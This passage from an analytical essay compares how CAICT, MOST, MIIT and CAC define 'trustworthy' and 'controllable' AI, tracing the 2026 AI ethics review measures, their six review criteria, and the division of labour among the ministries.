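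However, most of the reported results are anonymous, as ChinAI notes, though it calls the tests "very intriguing". Nine of the 15 models were Alibaba's, so at least five of those nine must have been rated medium or high risk, but customers can't tell which ones to avoid. Companies can publicize good results themselves. SenseTime's *A First in China*, a company announcement, advertises the highest possible rating, "Level 4+", in CAICT's "Trusted AI" evaluation of models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.

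The assessments have also spread into areas with little connection to the five characteristics. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to submit AI platforms for marketing and customer service to a first round of "capability" assessments. Such a test may help buyers, but it measures how well a product works more than whether anyone should trust it. It also brings more companies to CAICT, as we would expect if Sheehan's less flattering possibility were true.

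CAICT's dual role is another reason for doubt. It runs the secretariat of an alliance made up mostly of companies, and it also grades those companies' products. This gives it access to models and expertise that an outsider would struggle to get, but also a reason not to embarrass the alliance's members. The anonymous results are consistent with that motive, though CAICT might simply have promised anonymity to get companies to take part.

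CAICT openly acknowledges that the testing of large models worldwide lags behind their development and remains far from real use, that some developers cheat on leaderboards, and that methods for detecting test questions in training data are immature. On balance, CAICT's technical work has improved since 2021, but its limited disclosure makes that work less valuable to the public. The fees companies pay and the share of applicants that fail would be better evidence of whether rent seeking occurs than the number of test items.

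CAICT named its framework "trustworthy AI", but it now uses the term less consistently. In the 2025 report, it puts its own safety benchmark under the heading of "responsible" AI practice. It also uses "responsible" for what companies have done under the AI safety commitments that the AIIA published in December 2024. By the time of the report, 22 companies had signed these commitments, and in July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they were doing to keep them.

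### A hiring model under the three vocabularies

The choice of characteristics leaves out job losses caused by AI. In an invented example, a recruitment company that employs 1,000 people to read job applications buys a model to do the work. The model shortlists 20% of male applicants and 19% of equally qualified women. When testers reword applications without changing their content, its decision changes in one case in 200. Both results are within the limits that the testers set in advance. The company then dismisses 800 of the readers.

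An assessor using CAICT's five characteristics would ask whether the model is fair and robust, but also whether the company can explain a rejection to the applicant, whether it protects the applications from leaks, and whether the company or the model's supplier is responsible for mistakes. If the answers are good, the model deserves its certificate. The 800 dismissals would not affect the assessment.

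CAICT could fairly reply that no product test can settle a question of employment policy. The AIIA's pledge goes further. Article 13 calls on companies to help retrain people "whose jobs have been replaced" and to respond to questions about the future of work. A company that had signed the pledge would have some obligation to its former readers, though only as a matter of self-discipline. This is one of the pledge's commitments that did not become a characteristic of trustworthy AI.

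The MOST committee's principles for responsible AI don't mention employment, but the first would raise the question of whether the model serves the common well-being, and the third whether anyone is helping the dismissed readers adapt. The committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) again put human well-being first in its ethical norms of September 2021, two months after CAICT's paper. But well-being is open to interpretation, and the company could argue that faster hiring benefits thousands of applicants and employers, and that the third principle also favours upgrading industry. The committee offers no method for weighing these gains against the loss of 800 jobs.

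The Beijing AI Principles address the question most directly, since they advise caution in promoting applications that could have "huge impacts" on employment, but 800 jobs at one company may not count as huge. If every recruitment company in China bought the same model, the Principles would give grounds for asking for a slower introduction and training for the people affected, even though the model's test results had not changed.

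## How the ministries divide and contest the language

According to Sheehan, three official bodies each had their own approach to governing AI at the start of 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote binding rules for online algorithms. CAICT developed tests and certificates. MOST relied on ethical principles and asked universities and companies to set up internal committees to apply them.

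CAC's approach was the most mature and the most concerned with public opinion. Its August 2021 draft contained thirty rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news or video app. Companies would have to spread "positive energy" and to explain and remedy cases in which an algorithm had infringed a user's rights. MOST's approach was the lightest, letting companies supervise themselves. Sheehan thought this was out of step with an increasingly hands-on government and could weaken MOST's influence.

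### Competition and cooperation

Sheehan expected the three bodies to compete. His evidence in 2022 was mostly the reputation of Chinese ministries, and he documented no quarrel over AI. He called the ministries "notoriously competitive" in promoting their projects to the central leadership.

Sheehan (2023) reported in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that CAC raised its own concerns with the Party's Central Committee, drafted the regulations, and then brought in other ministries as co-signatories. MIIT signed the rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or AI-altered media), while MOST signed neither. CAC and MIIT had more say over online services than MOST. But MOST deals mainly with research, so its absence doesn't necessarily mean it lost a contest.

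The evidence of cooperation is stronger. CAC required companies to explain their algorithms, but Sheehan expected CAICT, whose experts were already working closely with CAC, to supply the tools for judging those explanations. He also expected many practical problems of trustworthy AI to surface first in the internal ethics committees that MOST was promoting.

Sheehan gives the example of guidelines from September 2021, in which CAC and eight other bodies, including MIIT and MOST, laid out three years of work on governing online algorithms. CAC was clearly the lead author, but Sheehan noticed new references to trustworthy algorithms and company ethics committees, and thought that MIIT and MOST had "likely" asked for them.

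That is an inference from vocabulary. MOST had called for ethics committees in July 2021, so the guidelines' reference to them probably came from MOST. The word "trustworthy" is weaker evidence of MIIT's influence, because the MOST committee used it too. The guidelines are dated 17 September, and eight days later the committee published ethical norms in which it called for AI to be "controllable and trustworthy".

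### "Controllable and trustworthy" in 2021 and 2026

The committee explained the Chinese phrase, 可控可信, in terms of what people may do. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives people the right to accept or reject an AI service, to withdraw from it at any time, and to stop the system. It also requires that AI always remain under human control. "Trustworthy" here seems to mean that people can rely on being able to withdraw from the system or stop it, since the requirement doesn't concern how well the system works.

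MIIT and nine other departments used the same phrase in their AI ethics review measures. The Chinese text is dated 20 March 2026, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported their release on 3 April. The measures cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks in areas such as human dignity, health, public order or the environment. This work has to pass a review, and Article 15 lists what the reviewers should look at.

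Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an English translation of the rules. To assess controllability and trustworthiness, reviewers check whether a model is robust enough to cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference. They also check whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation, and whether its makers have plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies.

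Both meanings keep a human in charge, but they can lead to different results. Suppose a delivery company develops an AI system that assigns orders to riders. To satisfy Article 15 on this point, the company could show that the system still works in a storm, that dispatchers can override it, and that someone will take over if it fails. A rider who would rather deal with a human dispatcher gains nothing from this unless the reviewers count riders among the system's users. Under the 2021 norms, the rider could claim a right to refuse, though the norms provide no way to enforce it.

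The documents' different purposes explain part of the change. A committee that reviews a project before it starts can examine a design and a plan more easily than how people will later exercise a right. But it could also ask whether the design includes a way to refuse or leave, and Article 15 doesn't include that question. The 2026 meaning is closer to what CAICT calls "reliable and controllable" than to what the MOST committee wrote in 2021.

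The division between MOST's meaning and MIIT's is not strict, however. In August 2026 MOST's website published ethics guidelines for research on AI in medical imaging that a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission had written. *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* (刘, 2026) lists their principles, which split the old pair by joining "controllable" with "safe" (安全可控) and "trustworthy" with "transparent" (透明可信). Qu Jingjing of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said the system's logic and its reading of images should be explainable and checkable. The guidelines also ask researchers to repeat their tests on different devices, in different hospitals and on different groups of people, a requirement in keeping with CAICT's approach.

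### The six review criteria

Five of the six criteria in Article 15 have counterparts among CAICT's characteristics of trustworthy AI, and five have counterparts among the basic requirements of the 2021 norms.

| AI ethics review measures, 2026 | MOST committee's norms, 2021 | CAICT's characteristics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Advancement of human welfare | None |
| Fairness and justice | Promotion of fairness and justice | Diversity and tolerance |
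| Controllability and trustworthiness | The same phrase, meaning a right to refuse, leave or stop | Reliable and controllable |
| Transparency and explainability | None among the six basic requirements | Transparent and explainable |
| Accountability and traceability | Strengthening of accountability | Clear responsibilities |
| Privacy protection | Protection of privacy and security | Data protection |
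| None | Improvement of ethical literacy | None |

The 2026 list looks like CAICT's five characteristics with human well-being, the value CAICT had left out, added at the top. Reviewers have to ask whether a project has social value and whether its benefits justify its risks, so they could at least raise the job losses a hiring model would cause. The fairness criterion also covers "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨), which would give the delivery riders an argument they couldn't base on CAICT's characteristics.

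But the drafting history makes it doubtful that MIIT started from CAICT's list. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates the draft that MIIT put out for comment in August 2025. Article 15 of that draft had only five criteria, none of them for privacy, and the fifth combined staff qualifications, social value and risk control. A drafter copying from CAICT is unlikely to have left out data protection. The final version made privacy a separate criterion and moved well-being from the end of the list to the beginning.

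Much of the remaining wording comes from MOST. Article 3 of the measures sets out seven principles for AI work. Five of them, from promoting human well-being to maintaining openness and transparency, appear in the same words and order in the general ethics review rules of 2023, which MOST led. The other two, "protect privacy and security" and "ensure controllability and trustworthiness", are word-for-word headings from the MOST committee's 2021 norms. The measures' stated purpose, to promote "fairness, justice, harmony, safety, and responsible innovation", combines a phrase from the norms with one from the 2023 rules.

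The industry ministry was thus promoting "responsible innovation" in 2026, while Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper under the science ministry, praised the result as trustworthy AI. Its English report on the measures carried the headline *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026).

### How MIIT came to lead on AI ethics

MOST's light approach became much firmer after 2021. In March 2022 the Central Committee and the State Council issued, in their own names, a version of the ministry's draft guidance on ethics committees.

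A year later the leadership reorganised the ministry. CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023) contains the decision to create a Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body with authority over science policy, and to make MOST its executive office. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission moved under the new Party commission. MOST also lost some duties to other ministries. Caixin's opinion piece *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023) lists MIIT among them.

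Observers disagreed about whether this weakened MOST. CSET's introduction to the plan says it did, and the ministry certainly lost money. MOST had managed more than 40 billion yuan of research funds in 2020, the most of any central department, and was now to stop managing individual projects. Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, argued that MOST gave up resources but gained authority, because it would staff a commission that Xi Jinping would probably chair. Xue Lan, the chairman of the MOST committee, told Caixin that a slimmer ministry did not make science less important to the central leadership. The losses that Naughton and colleagues stress, research projects and high-technology zones, have little to do with AI ethics, so the reform doesn't by itself explain why MIIT later took the lead in that area.

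In July 2023 Sheehan wrote that MOST's profile might rise again, partly because of its link to the new Party commission and partly because regulators were turning to the technology underneath online services. This partly happened in September, when MOST and nine other bodies, including MIIT but not CAC, signed the general ethics review rules with the commission's approval. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, advised companies that they might have to set up ethics committees once the rules took effect on 1 December. Article 4 makes these committees, previously only recommended, compulsory for organisations in AI, medicine and the life sciences whose research touches ethically sensitive areas.

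The rules also had effects below the national level. In December 2024 Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued a guide to ethics review that cites both the 2023 rules and the 2021 norms as its basis, even though the norms had no penalties.

In AI, however, MOST had to share the work. Under Article 29 of the 2026 measures, MOST coordinates the supervision of science and technology ethics overall, while MIIT, with other departments, is responsible for the ethics of AI. MIIT also leads in interpreting the measures. MOST still draws up the list of high-risk activities together with MIIT and shares registration data with the other departments, and its 2023 rules apply to anything the AI measures don't cover. Sheehan's forecast holds for MOST's role in science ethics generally, but MIIT gained more in AI.

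In 2022 Sheehan noted that MIIT's leaders had not yet issued their own policy document on trustworthy AI, and that doing so would be a strong sign of momentum behind CAICT's approach. The 2026 measures are only partly such a sign. They require robustness, explainability and traceability, much as CAICT would, but through ethics committees, which were MOST's idea. MIIT gained the lead by taking over MOST's instrument rather than by making CAICT's certificates compulsory.

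### What the review involves

The person in charge of an AI project applies to the organisation's ethics committee. The application describes the algorithms, the sources of data, the intended users and the ethical risks, with a plan for dealing with them. At least five members meet and normally decide within 30 days. They can ask for changes or refuse. They then review the project at least once a year. Small or routine cases can go to two members. An organisation without a suitable committee can hire an outside service centre.

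The measures probably do not require every company developing AI to have a committee, although Geopolitechs writes that they do. The measures refer back to Article 4 of the 2023 rules, which includes a condition about sensitive areas.

For high-risk work a second group of experts has to check the committee's decision, and follow-up reviews take place every six months. The list has three entries:

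- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision-making systems in situations that involve risks to safety or health

MIIT began to try this out almost at once, announcing a pilot programme in May 2026. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) says the programme would start in provinces that already have national pilot zones for AI. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* says it was to run from 1 June to 30 November, with one or two cities from each province. The provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk work, and the programme as a whole was to produce more than five standards. Requiring only three reviews in six months suggests that MIIT wanted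 to learn how to do them before asking for many. In August the ministry told a press conference that several cities were taking part, The Beijing News reported.

By then MIIT was also representing China internationally on AI ethics. In July 2026 it oversaw the release of an international action plan on AI ethics at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's summary of the plan includes "agile governance", a term the MOST committee had used for one of its 2019 principles.

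### Rivalry, borrowing or division of labour

One could argue that MOST and MIIT are rivals. MOST opened the field of AI ethics, and seven years later MIIT leads it at home and presents it to foreigners. Giving a competitor's phrase a new meaning is also something a rival might do.

The drafts give this reading little support. MOST was one of the eleven bodies behind the August 2025 draft, which already divided powers between MIIT and MOST as the final version does. The drafters later changed the title, the criteria and the number of issuing bodies, but not this division. The two ministries may have fought over it before August 2025, but nothing on the public record shows that they did.

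CAC requires companies to register algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, a category very close to the second entry on the high-risk list. Under Article 26 of the measures, a developer may skip the second expert review if its system already has to go through registration or approval under the rules for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and that process covers ethics. This spares a chatbot company from having two authorities check the same thing. It also keeps experts chosen by other authorities away from CAC's core business. The exemption would make sense either as sensible administration or as a defence of CAC's territory, and we can't tell from the text alone which it was.

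Both ministries may have drawn on the same foreign documents, which would help explain why both ended up with fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Geopolitechs finds the six criteria broadly in line with the OECD's principles and the EU's AI Act, though with more weight on control and risk prevention. Sheehan also found CAICT's idea of trustworthy AI very similar to American and European ones, and compared MOST's method to that of UNESCO and the OECD.

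But foreign models don't explain why 可控可信 passed from a MOST text into an MIIT one with a different meaning, and they don't account well for "algorithmic exploitation". Sheehan traces the protections for workers in CAC's 2021 rules to public anger in China over food delivery riders' conditions, and the 2026 phrase probably has the same origin. Chinese policymakers found a convenient list in foreign vocabulary, but their reasons for regulating were mostly domestic. Sheehan also judged that being a world leader in AI regulation was only a "nice-to-have" for them.

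Division of labour fits the documents best. MOST sets the general rules for science ethics, MIIT applies them to AI, and CAC deals with services that reach the public. An MIIT text that has to fit under MOST's rules will naturally repeat MOST's principles and, because MIIT deals with industry, spell them out as properties of products. Rivalry could still have influenced who received which task, since the division of labour doesn't show how the ministries arrived at it.

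CAICT has the least visible role. It is not among the eleven bodies behind the draft, but it may have more influence over what happens next. The measures call for a system of ethics standards and for more testing and certification, which is the kind of work CAICT does. MIIT's plan for a technical committee on AI standards puts the secretariat at CAICT and lists "trustworthy governance" and technology ethics among the standards to develop first. Article 15 requires a model to be robust without specifying how robust, so whoever writes the standard will largely decide what a company has to do to be "controllable and trustworthy".

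A national AI law could change this arrangement. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing one, and Sheehan thought a draft might appear later that year or in 2024. The 2026 measures don't mention such a law, and their penalties rely on the existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. For now, the boundaries between the ministries' tasks depend on joint rules that the ministries have labelled a trial.
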